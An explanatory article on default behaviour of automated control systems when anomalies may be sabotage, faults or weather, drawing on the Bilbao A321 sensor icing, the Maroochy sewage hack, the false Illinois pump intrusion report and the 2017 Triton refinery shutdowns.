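# How autonomous systems should act when sabotage, faults and natural events look the same

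## The problem and the choices open to a machine

Driverless cars, spacecraft and industrial control systems (the computers, sensors and actuators that run a refinery or a water network) act on sensor readings. Occasionally they encounter an anomaly, which is an unexpected reading, whatever its cause. An attack, a broken part or an unusual event could each explain it. What the system does before anyone finds the cause is its default behaviour. This may be only to carry on as before, and the system's designers usually chose it years earlier.

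In an invented waterworks, one pump supplies three tanks. The first tank's inlet valve is shut, so its level should hold steady or fall. A gauge measures the level every ten minutes, and between two measurements the reading rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If water really is entering at that rate, the tank will overflow in another ten minutes and flood the electrical room below. The nearest technician is forty minutes away.

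If a gauge shows the water in a tank rising, a valve may be leaking, or the gauge may have failed while the water level stayed the same. Both are faults, which are accidental defects in hardware, software or wiring. Someone may instead have falsified the signal on its way to the controller. That would be an attack, which is deliberate interference with a system, its sensors or its communications. Sabotage is an attack meant to damage or disrupt. A cloudburst may also be sending floodwater in through the hatch. That is an environmental event, a real change in the world that produces unusual readings, as ice, a power cut or a solar storm can. Knowing the category is not enough to tell whether a reading is true. A leaking valve and a failed gauge are both faults, but the tank is actually filling only in the case of the leak.

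The meaning of "fault" varies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, uses the word for the cause of any error, so an attack is a "malicious fault". In the narrower sense, a fault is always an accident, so an attack is not a fault.

### Acting before the diagnosis

The reading raises three separate questions: whether something is wrong, what caused it, and what to do now. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) has a term for each. Failure detection means determining that "something unexpected occurred". Fault identification means determining the possible causes. Failure response means acting to keep or regain control of the system's state.

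A tool that detects a problem can't necessarily identify its cause. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation in networks of solar panels and batteries, where anomaly detectors flag abnormal behavior and a team of analysts then works out the cause, slowly and largely by hand. Faults can also go undetected. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit between two lines of a solar array may carry too little current to trip the protection.

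At the waterworks, the third question must be answered first, because the ten minutes will run out before the forty-minute diagnosis is finished. NASA's handbook calls the shorter interval the "time to criticality", the time it takes for the effects of a failure to irrevocably compromise an objective. When a diagnosis takes longer than that, the machine follows whatever default is in place, and leaving the pump running is one such default.

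More instruments would help, up to a point. A second gauge could show that the first is broken, but it would not distinguish a leak from a flood. The plant would need a flow meter on the inlet to do that, and the meter could also break or be compromised by an attacker.

However, no instrument measures intent. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints and judged 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. Their scheme separates malicious from non-malicious human faults by the objective of the person responsible. If a worn gauge and an attacker both send "80 per cent", the controller receives the same number. They also point out that an intrusion attempt closely resembles a natural disturbance that gets in through missing shielding, since each usually needs an existing weakness.

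Spacecraft engineers have faced this problem longer than most, because nobody can go and inspect a craft in flight. Their usual answer is "safing", in which the craft drops its current goals for a reduced set that preserves the craft itself. NASA wants the safing strategy to work "regardless of the cause", even where engineers cannot think of a fault that would produce the situation. SOLAR-1, a US space-weather satellite, went into such a mode at about 05:36 UTC on 12 June 2026, after power trips and then alarms from its attitude control and flight software. *Update #1* (2026), issued by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA more than six and a half hours later, said that engineers were still diagnosing the problem and that all of the satellite's data remained unavailable.

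A cause-independent response is one that is acceptable whether the anomaly is an attack, a fault or an environmental event. Stopping the pump at the waterworks might qualify. It ends the danger from a leaking valve, and it does little harm if the gauge is dead, provided that the other two tanks hold several hours of water. It does nothing about floodwater, but it does not make the flood worse. If the other tanks are nearly empty, however, stopping the pump cuts off customers because of what may be a broken gauge. Whether a response is cause-independent therefore depends on the state of the plant at the time. The cause must still be identified eventually, because someone has to decide when to restart the pump.

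### Safe states and ways of failing

Engineers have terms for what a system does after a failure, but for a long time they used them loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many papers on automated driving used "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" without defining them, and that others used them in contradictory ways. The definitions they propose instead build on ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

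A safe state is a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". A lift standing at a floor with its doors open is one example. The definition allows some risk. In ISO 26262, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people, not damage to property.

The taxonomy then classifies a system by what it can still do when a particular combination of faults, $f$, is present. Its operability $o(f)$ is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. If the system still provides the function, the taxonomy also compares the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance of a fault-free system, $p_{nom}$.

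| Term | Condition | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | The system ceases its function and goes to a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state | Train air brakes: a loss of air pressure applies the brakes and the train stops |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f)<p_{nom}$ | The system provides its function below nominal performance, in a safe state | A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly |
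| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f)\geq p_{nom}$ | The system provides its function with at least nominal performance, in a safe state | Electronic car steering with two motors, either of which can do the whole job |
| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | The system cannot maintain a safe state | A car whose only brake line bursts on a hill |

In the steering example, how a failure is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". If motor A develops a fault and drops to zero torque, the motor has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B covers the full range of torque that the car needs, and fail-degraded if it covers less but still enough to drive safely.

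A label also holds only for the combinations of faults it was based on. Car makers commonly assume that faults occur one at a time. Stolte and colleagues note that even under such an assumption, a single combination that the design does not cover invalidates a label for the whole system. This matters for attacks because an attacker may cause failures that the designers did not list.

In *Cybersecurity in the Context of Fail-Operational Systems*, Schmidt, Dannebaum and colleagues (2024) use "fail-operational" less strictly, to include some reduced performance. They also warn that safety and security requirements can contradict each other in these systems, where staying available is itself a safety goal.

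Stopping is the fail-safe choice, and carrying on in a reduced way is the fail-degraded one. The taxonomy does not cover the remaining default, asking a person, because that determines who decides but not what the machine does in the meantime. Passing a decision to a person, on site or at a distance, is generally called escalation. For driverless vehicles, the industry standard SAE J3016 uses the term "remote assistance" when a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle in a situation it cannot manage.

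Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside the conditions its designers planned for, calls a remote operator, and starts through the site under guidance. If the radio link then degrades, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the car may have no safe way to stop because its own software wasn't designed to work there. A machine whose default is to call a human therefore needs a second default for while it waits and for when no answer comes.

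### How far away the safe state is

A waterworks can easily reach a safe state by turning off its pumps and shutting its valves. It can usually stay that way for hours, though it delivers no water in the meantime. A train can also reach a safe state easily, since it can brake to a stop at almost any point on its route.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it reaches a runway, perhaps hours away, so it must keep flying until then. The certification rules of EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, therefore require manufacturers to show that a large aeroplane can continue "safe flight and landing" after any single failure in its flight controls, with certain exclusions. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), a comparison of aviation with computer security, explains that aviation safety means continuing to operate in the presence of error, intentional or not.

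Stopping is less reliably safe for a car than for a train. A driverless car in trouble can aim for what SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, in which the car is stable and stopped to reduce the risk of a crash. Stolte and colleagues argue that this need not be a safe state, because the remaining risk may still exceed what is acceptable. Brettin and colleagues report an earlier simulation by several of their group in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the simulation's assumptions about braking force and reaction times, stopping that way could be unsafe.

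Whether a spacecraft can safely enter safe mode depends on the stage of its mission. On 4 April 2025 the Juno probe went into safe mode twice during a close pass of Jupiter. NASA explained that this meant suspending nonessential functions and concentrating on tasks such as communication and power. Entering safe mode in the middle of an orbit insertion could lose the mission, because the engine burn cannot be postponed while the fault is diagnosed. According to NASA's handbook, such critical events usually require a fail-operational response.

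### Redundancy, and what a vote assumes

Systems that must keep running rely heavily on redundancy, with several sensors or computers doing the same job so that a bad one can be found by comparison. If two gauges on a tank disagree, the controller can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can use the value on which two agree and discard the other. This method, called majority voting, keeps the plant running when one gauge fails, even if nobody knows why it failed.

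The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose that each gauge is wrong on one day in a hundred ($p = 0.01$), and that the three fail independently. The chance that at least two are wrong on the same day is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about one day in 3,400. Two independent failures will also seldom land on the same wrong value, so the controller would often find no majority at all, which is at least a warning.

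If a hard frost also disables two or more gauges together on one day in a thousand, at least two gauges are wrong on about one day in 770, and the frost accounts for more than three quarters of those days. Making every gauge twice as reliable only reduces this to about one day in 930. Worse, gauges that freeze together may well freeze at similar values, so the wrong readings would agree.

*A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) states that a vote among three components masks a fault on the assumption that only one can fail at a time. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) lists the usual reasons failures are not independent, including a shared power supply, common input data and similar surroundings. In the newer design in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System* (2025), each sensor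 sends its health status along with its measurement, but the design still assumes that a minimum number of units have no permanent fault.

An attacker can deliberately defeat a majority vote among sensors. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) considers a robot with three sensors, two of them corrupted and consistent with each other. The vote accepts those two and flags the uncorrupted one as faulty. If the attacker interferes with the robot's motors instead, all three sensors correctly report the wrong movement, so they agree and the vote raises no alarm.

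Weather did the same to an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board as it climbed out of Bilbao in the rain on 5 November 2014. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air. According to the German accident investigators' interim report (BFU, 2015), the first vane stuck at 4.2 degrees about eight minutes after take-off, and the second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The flight computers compared each sensor's value with the mean of all three to reject any outlier. Unless they had rejected one of the first two sensors, they used only those two for their calculations.

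When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the false angle was above the limit for that speed, so the stall protection pushed the nose down. The descent rate reached about 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the nose dropped, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was the only one working.

The vote also misled the crew and the technicians on the ground. The crew levelled off but had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. An onboard fault message named sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, with no effect. At 08:52, about 48 minutes after the dive began, the technicians first wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Seven minutes later the crew switched off the second unit, which put the aircraft into a mode without that protection, and the controls behaved normally again.

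When the manufacturer later examined the three sensors with BFU present, nobody found damage, dirt or a defect that would explain the blockage, but ice leaves little behind. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) concluded that certain makes of sensor were more susceptible to adverse environmental conditions, and ordered airlines to replace the two on the pilots' sides with another type. Airlines could keep the older type in the standby position, so the three sensors no longer had to share the same weakness.

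### Four questions for every incident

Incidents on an airliner and in a water network have little in common on the surface, but the same questions fit both:

1. What did the readings show?
2. What did the system do by default?
3. How long did it take to establish the cause?
4. Would another default have done better?

The third question often has two answers, one for the first correct guess and another for the investigators' formal finding. On the A321, the guess took 48 minutes, and the investigation was still open four months later. The fourth question calls for judgement, and a fair answer uses only what was available at the time. After the Bilbao incident, Airbus told crews who met the same behaviour to switch off two of the three units. A computer that did this automatically whenever two sensors stuck might have prevented the dive. But it would first have needed a way to tell a stuck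 sensor from a steady climb, and it would have left the aircraft without stall protection if the high angle had been real.

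## Two water utilities where the wrong cause was named: Maroochy 2000 and Illinois 2011

Investigators sometimes settle on the wrong cause of an anomaly before they find the right one. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000, a sewerage utility and its contractor spent nearly two months looking for faults while someone was attacking the control system. In Illinois in 2011, a state intelligence centre made the opposite mistake and reported that an intrusion from Russia had caused a water pump to fail.

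### Maroochy: an attack taken for teething faults

Maroochy Shire was a rural and tourist district of about 120,000 people, roughly 100 kilometres north of Brisbane. Its sewers carried some 35 million litres a day, with 142 pumping stations to lift sewage where it could not flow downhill. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008), which draws heavily on court evidence, describes a small computer at each station that started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms by radio to a central computer and took instructions from it.

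Maroochy's control system was new in January 2000 and already had faults, though never more than three or four a day. Late that month, the number rose sharply. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), some pumps ran continually and others switched off unexpectedly, sometimes without an alarm. Stations locked up, their settings changed, and the central computer kept losing contact with them.

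The council suspected the installation and called back Hunter Watertech, the contractor responsible for it. The contractor's engineers reinstalled the system, checked it thoroughly and found it in working order, but the faults continued. Operators inspected pipes and valves at the stations and also found nothing wrong. They had little other evidence, because the system kept no log and reported only simple conditions such as "pump running" or "tank full".

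In early February Hunter Watertech added a program that recorded control messages and radio traffic. On 16 March its engineers confirmed that a person was causing the faults.

Throughout these weeks the stations kept executing whatever commands they received. Abrams and Weiss found that the system had no cyber security defences, so a station could not treat a doubtful command differently from a good one.

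### Why the first belief was reasonable

Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewerage, later explained that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. *Utility hack led to security overhaul* (Crawford, 2006) reports a conference talk that year in which Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, described two early suspected causes, a neighbouring control system and badly implemented software. Both were ordinary explanations, while sabotage had almost no precedent. Abrams and Weiss call Maroochy the first widely known case of someone maliciously breaking into a control system.

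Bayes' rule shows why watching the pumps could not change anyone's mind. The odds of an attack after seeing some evidence $E$ are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier that evidence is under an attack than under a fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{fault}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{attack})}{P(E\mid \text{fault})}$$

A bad installation is about as likely to stop a pump as an attacker is, so for a stopped pump the last fraction is close to 1. If the engineers initially thought an attack was a thousand times less likely than a fault, one stopped pump should not have changed that estimate, and fifty more would have given them little reason to change it.

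The reinstallation provided better evidence. Faults in a new system usually become rarer as engineers fix them, and a clean installation should remove errors left by a bad one, but these faults multiplied. Stringfellow noted that after the reinstallation, station settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically. By then, the system's newness was a much weaker explanation for the faults, although a defect in the product itself would also have persisted after a reinstallation.

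### What the logs added

The operators could see what was going wrong from how the pumps behaved. The new logs also showed them which messages had come before the problems and which station was listed as the sender of each message.

Hunter Watertech's investigator, Mr Yager, saw that the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number from 14 to 3. No station now had the number 14, so any later message labelled 14 had to be false. On 16 March the system malfunctioned again, and the messages responsible were labelled 14.

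With this step Yager created a reading that a fault would hardly ever produce. Radio noise might occasionally garble an address, but it would not repeatedly produce well-formed commands from a station that did not exist. If such messages are 10,000 times more likely in an attack than without one (an invented figure, like the thousand above), the odds go from a thousand to one against an attack to ten to one in favour.

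Tripcony also described how a systems engineer was changing the settings at some pumping stations at about 11 one night and noticed that they were being changed back. This went on for half an hour. Tripcony's colleagues concluded that a person was responsible, although a software defect can also restore an old setting.

The council also had to show that the messages did not come from its own equipment, according to Computerwoche's *Conference tackles critical infrastructure issues*. This was difficult because people repairing the system sent messages too. At the trial, the defence produced three identical messages sent on one day from three different addresses. The prosecution blamed the defendant for only one. The defence argued that if the other two had an innocent origin, the third might too. Engineers testified that staff had sent the other two while trying to undo the damage.

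Some of the useful evidence could be found away from the pumps. Idaho National Laboratory, which developed a procedure to help operators judge whether an anomaly has a malicious cause, identified 16 signs that accompanied the earliest phase of the attack. It rated three of them as easy to notice, and two of those were pieces of equipment missing from the contractor's stock. A stocktake in January might therefore have raised suspicion before any logging did. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and someone would still have had to connect a missing radio with a malfunctioning pump.

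### From the right answer to the spill

The engineers identified the right cause on 16 March, but the worst damage came ten days later. Yager excluded the false messages for a while, but then briefly lost access to the network. The faults became more frequent and more severe until the central computer could no longer control the system properly. The council sent workers out to run the affected pumps by hand.

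There was too much for them to do. On 26 March the Boomba Street pumping station failed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. This was roughly what the whole shire produced in half an hour. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. An environmental official said that marine life died and the creek water turned black. (Crawford's article has "millions of gallons", but 800,000 litres is only about 211,000.)

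The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Crawford reported that the utility later paid at least A$75,000 to change every lock at its pumping stations. The environmental regulator was also trying to prosecute the utility, which had to "let it slip" that it believed it was the victim of an attack.

On the evening of 23 April someone disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. At about ten o'clock police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, Hunter Watertech's former site supervisor on the project. He had resigned in December 1999, and in January the council had turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss write in their overview that a policeman stopped him by chance for a traffic violation, but in their detailed account they write that he was under surveillance by then. Tripcony also recalled private investigators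 watching the roads for his car. The car contained a pumping-station computer belonging to Hunter Watertech, and a laptop whose start-up and shut-down times matched the times of the attacks in Yager's logs.

A jury convicted Boden on 30 counts in 2001, and he received a two-year sentence. In May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, according to the case summary in Queensland Judgments, although Abrams and Weiss record the appeal as rejected. The guilty verdicts concerned acts from about 28 February onwards, so they do not establish what caused each of the January faults. Some of those may have been ordinary faults, as everyone first assumed.

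The attacks ended with the arrest, but the fault count did not return to normal until October, almost six months later. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the delay to problems that had compounded during the attack. During those months, operators were again dealing with faults in a system that had no intruder.

### Illinois: a failed pump taken for an attack

The Curran-Gardner Public Water District serves customers around Springfield, Illinois. On 10 November 2011 the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a state "fusion center" that pools intelligence from police and other agencies, circulated a note headed "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". The centre's analysts described anomalous behaviour in the district's control system and alleged that an intruder at an internet address in Russia had caused the system to power on and off, burning out a pump.

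The US government's response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, heard about the note on 16 November. Its analysts examined a log file and found nothing to support the claim. On 20 November specialists flew to Illinois, where they interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected more logs. Two days later the Department of Homeland Security announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. ICS-CERT published its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) on 23 November. The team also found no evidence that anyone had stolen credentials or that the system's supplier had done anything malicious. The pump failure never affected customers.

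The contractor who had helped set up the control system explained the Russian address to *Wired* magazine about a week later. He had been on a family holiday in Russia that June when the district asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. In November, a computer repairman checking the failed pump's control system found the address in the logs. The contractor's username was beside it, but he said nobody called him before the report went out. ICS-CERT's wording fits his explanation, because the team ruled out "malicious or unauthorized traffic" from Russia, which would not include his login.

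The two utilities' logs supported very different conclusions. At Maroochy, Yager could match false messages to malfunctions as they happened. At Curran-Gardner, the login from a foreign address came about five months before the pump burned out, and the state centre had no evidence of what the supposed intruder had done in between. Both events were unusual, but that did not mean they were related.

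ICS-CERT still did not know on 23 November why the pump had failed. A finding of "no evidence of an intrusion" also does not prove that none took place, since it depends on what the utility recorded. But once the login had been explained, only the pump failure was left to explain, and pumps often fail without sabotage.

### How the false report spread

Joe Weiss, the control-system security expert who had co-written the Maroochy study three years earlier, made the state centre's note public. Nextgov's *DHS Finds No Evidence Hackers Penetrated Illinois Water Plant* reported that some computer experts warned against jumping to conclusions about a state-sponsored attack. It also noted that the incident would have been the first compromise of a critical infrastructure system in the United States if the claim had been true. Officials had recently been warning about such attacks.

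The claim also spread inside the government, according to a Senate subcommittee investigation published in 2012 and summarised in Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*. The Department of Homeland Security had publicly blamed the state centre for spreading unsubstantiated claims, but its own intelligence office had repeated them in a report to Congress and the intelligence agencies. That report came out about 15 November, five days after the state's and a day before the department's control-system specialists first heard of the claim. When investigators found no intrusion, the intelligence office neither corrected its report nor told readers that the information was wrong.

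The cause of a more recent incident in Florida is still unresolved. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and immediately changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff announced that an intruder had changed the setting remotely. Industry publications then listed the incident as an attack, including the Australian Water Association's *Beyond digital protecting public health from water sector cybersecurity risks*. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager called it a "non-event" and blamed an employee's error, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. The operator was right to restore the setting in either case, because it was dangerous regardless of who had changed it.

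### What each error cost

Maroochy's losses were far larger, but the wrong diagnosis accounts for only part of them, because the spill happened after the engineers had corrected the diagnosis. The mistake did delay the search for the attacker. Police arrested Boden 38 days after the engineers recognised the attack. Had the engineers recognised it when they installed the logging program, around 8 February, and had the search taken equally long, police would have caught him around 17 March, nine days before the spill. This estimate is generous, since the engineers had no logged messages to work from in early February, but it suggests that an earlier diagnosis may well have prevented the spill.

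In Illinois the mistake caused no pollution and did not interrupt anyone's water supply, but it put a contractor under suspicion, took up federal investigators' time and left Congress with false information. It probably also made the next warning a little less believable. None of the published accounts quantifies these effects.

Faults are too common for utilities to presume an attack each time, even though missing an attack does much more harm than a false alarm. A system with only two faults a day has more than 700 a year, and nobody can send a federal team to each of them. Operators who treated every fault as an attack would soon stop taking warnings of an attack seriously.

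Much simpler steps were available at both utilities. One was Hunter Watertech's logging program, which would have been useful even if every fault had turned out to be accidental. In Illinois, a telephone call to the contractor would probably have been enough. An operator can reasonably take such steps while an attack still seems unlikely, but telling Congress that Russia has broken a pump requires far better evidence. Ruling out an attack too early is also risky, as staff at a refinery found in 2017 after misreading a safety shutdown as an ordinary failure.

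### What the controllers should have done

Stopping the pumps was not a safe default at Maroochy. Unlike a waterworks, a sewage pumping station can't stay switched off for long, because sewage keeps arriving and the station eventually overflows. This happens whatever the cause of the trouble, though heavy rain brings the overflow sooner.

The council eventually sent workers to the stations, which was reasonable but hard to scale. If a station can hold two hours of sewage with its pump off, and a worker needs half an hour to drive there and empty it, one worker can look after four stations. Covering all 142 would take 36 workers on duty around the clock. Only some of Maroochy's stations were in trouble at any one time, but the workers could not predict which would be next, and they could not rely on the alarms to find out.

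A better default would probably have been for each station to ignore the radio and run its pump from a float switch, which starts the pump when the sewage is high and stops it when the sewage is low. In this fail-degraded response, the station keeps pumping, but the central computer can no longer coordinate it with its neighbours. The response would have worked about equally well whether the cause was a bad installation, interference from another radio system or an attack. A false alarm would have done little harm, so the station could have switched over at the first sign of contradictory commands, without waiting seven weeks for a diagnosis.

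A float switch would have helped at Maroochy only if it were wired directly to the pump, bypassing the station computer, whose settings kept changing. It could not have kept a station running if the pump itself had broken. In a storm, stations that all pump independently could overload the ones downstream. The shire would also have needed to run on float switches for months, but engineers usually design a fallback to last for hours or days.

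The controller's task was easier at Curran-Gardner. If a pump keeps switching on and off, the controller can limit the number of restarts, shut the motor down before it overheats, start a spare pump if there is one and alert an operator. It can do all of this without knowing whether someone in Russia was responsible. The district could evidently manage without the pump, since its customers noticed nothing. Without knowing why the pump failed, it is impossible to say whether such limits would have saved it.

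The suspected cause should have changed how the district handled remote access. If the district thought an intruder had an account on its system, it had good reason to suspend outside logins until it had checked who was using them. The contractor would then presumably have been among the first to complain, and that might have explained the Russian address.

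## A refinery that shut down safely and restarted too soon, 2017

In June and again in August 2017, the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery shut the plant down after intruders had tampered with the controllers. Both shutdowns left the plant in a safe state, although nobody on site knew the cause. Staff blamed the first on a mechanical fault and restarted the plant about a week later, while the intruders were still in its network.

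### A second controller whose job is to stop the plant

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the levels production needs. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that halts the process when it becomes unsafe. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes its purpose as preventing failures that could cause damage, injury or death. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the safety controller closes the feed valve, whatever the ordinary system is doing.

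The shutdown system has to act quickly. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes how engineers analyse the "process safety time" to prove that the system can reach a safe state before something fails. This is much the same idea as NASA's time to criticality. If a vessel would burst 60 seconds after a valve sticks, the sensor, controller and shut-off valve must finish their work in less than that, which leaves no time to phone a supervisor. The news service E&E News compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker, which trips without human approval.

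The Saudi refinery used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three redundant processors that check one another. If the processors disagree about the program itself, majority voting is less help, because nobody can be sure the controller will respond to the next dangerous pressure. The controller therefore halts the plant when that check fails, even if every pressure and temperature is normal.

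### Two shutdowns, nine weeks apart

The refinery is part of a chemical complex on the Red Sea coast run by Petro Rabigh, a joint venture between Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. The US indictment over the intrusion did not name the site. Hart Energy reported that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh.

In early June 2017 one safety controller tripped and took part of the complex offline, although everything else seemed to be working. In August six controllers tripped on a Friday evening. According to E&E News, the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) explains that the program had failed a validation check between the redundant processors.

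Even then, staff did not immediately conclude that it was an attack. Julian Gutmanis, an incident responder working in Saudi Arabia, told the podcaster Jack Rhysider that the plant first asked him to join a call about "mechanical issues". When he pressed for details, the staff mentioned odd logins on a Friday night, and he asked to fly out immediately. His team arrived about two weeks after the shutdown and found the intruders' files on an engineering computer. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*, Schneider's own technicians at first mistook the files for everyday plant software.

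It therefore took about eleven weeks to connect the June shutdown to an attack, and about two weeks to connect the August one. Idaho National Laboratory says the attack was fully understood only in November, when the security company Dragos released its analysis of the malware, which researchers call Triton or Trisis.

Published accounts disagree on several details. Two of the main accounts, Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) and CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), both report a conference talk by Gutmanis.

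| | June shutdown | August shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June, which was a Friday (Idaho National Laboratory); a Saturday (E&E News, Dark Reading, CyberScoop) | 4 August (Idaho National Laboratory, E&E News); 7 August (Dark Reading) |
| Controllers that tripped | One | Six |
| Time out of action | Seven days (Idaho National Laboratory); about a week (CyberScoop) | Ten days (Idaho National Laboratory); more than a week (E&E News); about a week (CyberScoop) |

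The cost is even less certain. Idaho National Laboratory puts the revenue lost in August at about $938,000 but also describes a complete shutdown of the facility. Both are unlikely to be right. Argaam, a Saudi financial news outlet, gives the company's 2017 revenue as 34.2 billion riyals, or roughly $25 million a day. At that rate, $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. Either most of the complex kept running or the figure covers only part of the lost revenue. Despite the shutdowns, the company made a profit in the first nine months of 2017, which Argaam attributed partly to a "stable production process".

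### Why stopping was the right default

The controllers could detect that their processors no longer matched, but not that an intruder had caused the mismatch. A failing memory chip or an engineer's botched update might have caused it too. Stopping was the right response to any of these causes, because each could have left the plant without working protection.

Asking a person would probably have gone worse than shutting down. The weekend crew on duty that Friday evening would have seen normal screens and a normal plant, and could reasonably have told the controller to carry on. Running at reduced output would have made an accident less severe, but the plant would still have relied on a safety system that someone else could alter. Gutmanis said the worst case was an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill within moments.

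This was partly luck. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article circulated by the mailing list InfoSec News, a flaw in the intruders' own code exposed them. A redundancy check detects a mismatch regardless of who caused it, so a more careful intruder might have left nothing to detect.

### What the June investigation looked at

A mechanical fault was a sensible first guess, just as a bad installation had been at Maroochy. The complex had broken down often. Industrial Info Resources' *Utility Failure Halts Petro Rabigh's Refinery Operations* (2013) describes a 20-day emergency shutdown after the site lost power and steam in December 2012. A second power cut, in September 2013, cost about $66.7 million, according to Zawya Dow Jones (2013). Suratman's *Saudi Arabia's Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex* (2014) reports that an air supply unit failed in August 2014. The operators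 restarted it the same day, but the disruption cost $8 million.

Reuters' *Saudi PetroRabigh says restarts VDU after unscheduled maintenance* (2015) put the cost of one repair to a distillation unit at $26.7 million. In 2016 the company stopped its ethane cracker for three weeks because of turbine damage, according to Aswad's *Saudi Aramco JV to shut unit for second time in recent months* (2016). Early in 2017 another unit shutdown affected every plant on the site, Argaam reported. This brought the total to six stoppages in about four and a half years, all with ordinary explanations. By contrast, no malware had targeted a safety system before this one, according to Jeffries and colleagues.

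In the June investigation, according to Dark Reading's account of the talk, Schneider collected logs and diagnostic data from the controller, examined its mechanics and studied the data in its own laboratory. Nobody carried out a cybersecurity analysis. Gutmanis called the investigation "insufficient" and said that Schneider should have investigated what had happened across the whole plant. When his own team did so in August, it found unexplained connections between the office network and the plant's engineering computers, and learned that the company's antivirus software had flagged a hacking tool.

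Schneider said in a statement to Dark Reading in January 2019 that it was not on site in June. According to the company, the refinery removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only test whether the parts worked. It found no fault and sent them back. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the refinery before taking the controller away, and Rhysider also says the manufacturer visited the site.

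It is also unclear who decided that the cause was mechanical. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the conclusion to the refinery's engineers in one passage and to Schneider's in another. If Schneider's statement is right, its laboratory never found a mechanical fault. The earlier breakdowns had each involved an identifiable fault, such as a lost power supply or a damaged turbine, but in June the safety controller shut down the refinery and then passed its tests. This result didn't prove an attack, because intermittent faults sometimes disappear on the test bench. But it made a broken part less likely, and the refinery apparently took it to mean that it could restart.

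### What to establish before restarting

Restarting a refinery should require stronger evidence than stopping it. While the plant is running, a safety controller may have less than a minute to act, so doubt is reason enough to stop. After a shutdown, waiting mainly costs money. The refinery still holds dangerous materials, but its operators have hours or days to find out what happened.

Operators can't wait for a complete explanation, however. It took until November to understand the malware properly, and idling the whole complex for three months, at $25 million a day, would have meant more than $2 billion in lost sales. In June the operators needed only to make sure that the plant would be safe to run under every explanation they had not yet ruled out, including a bad component, a mistaken change and an intruder.

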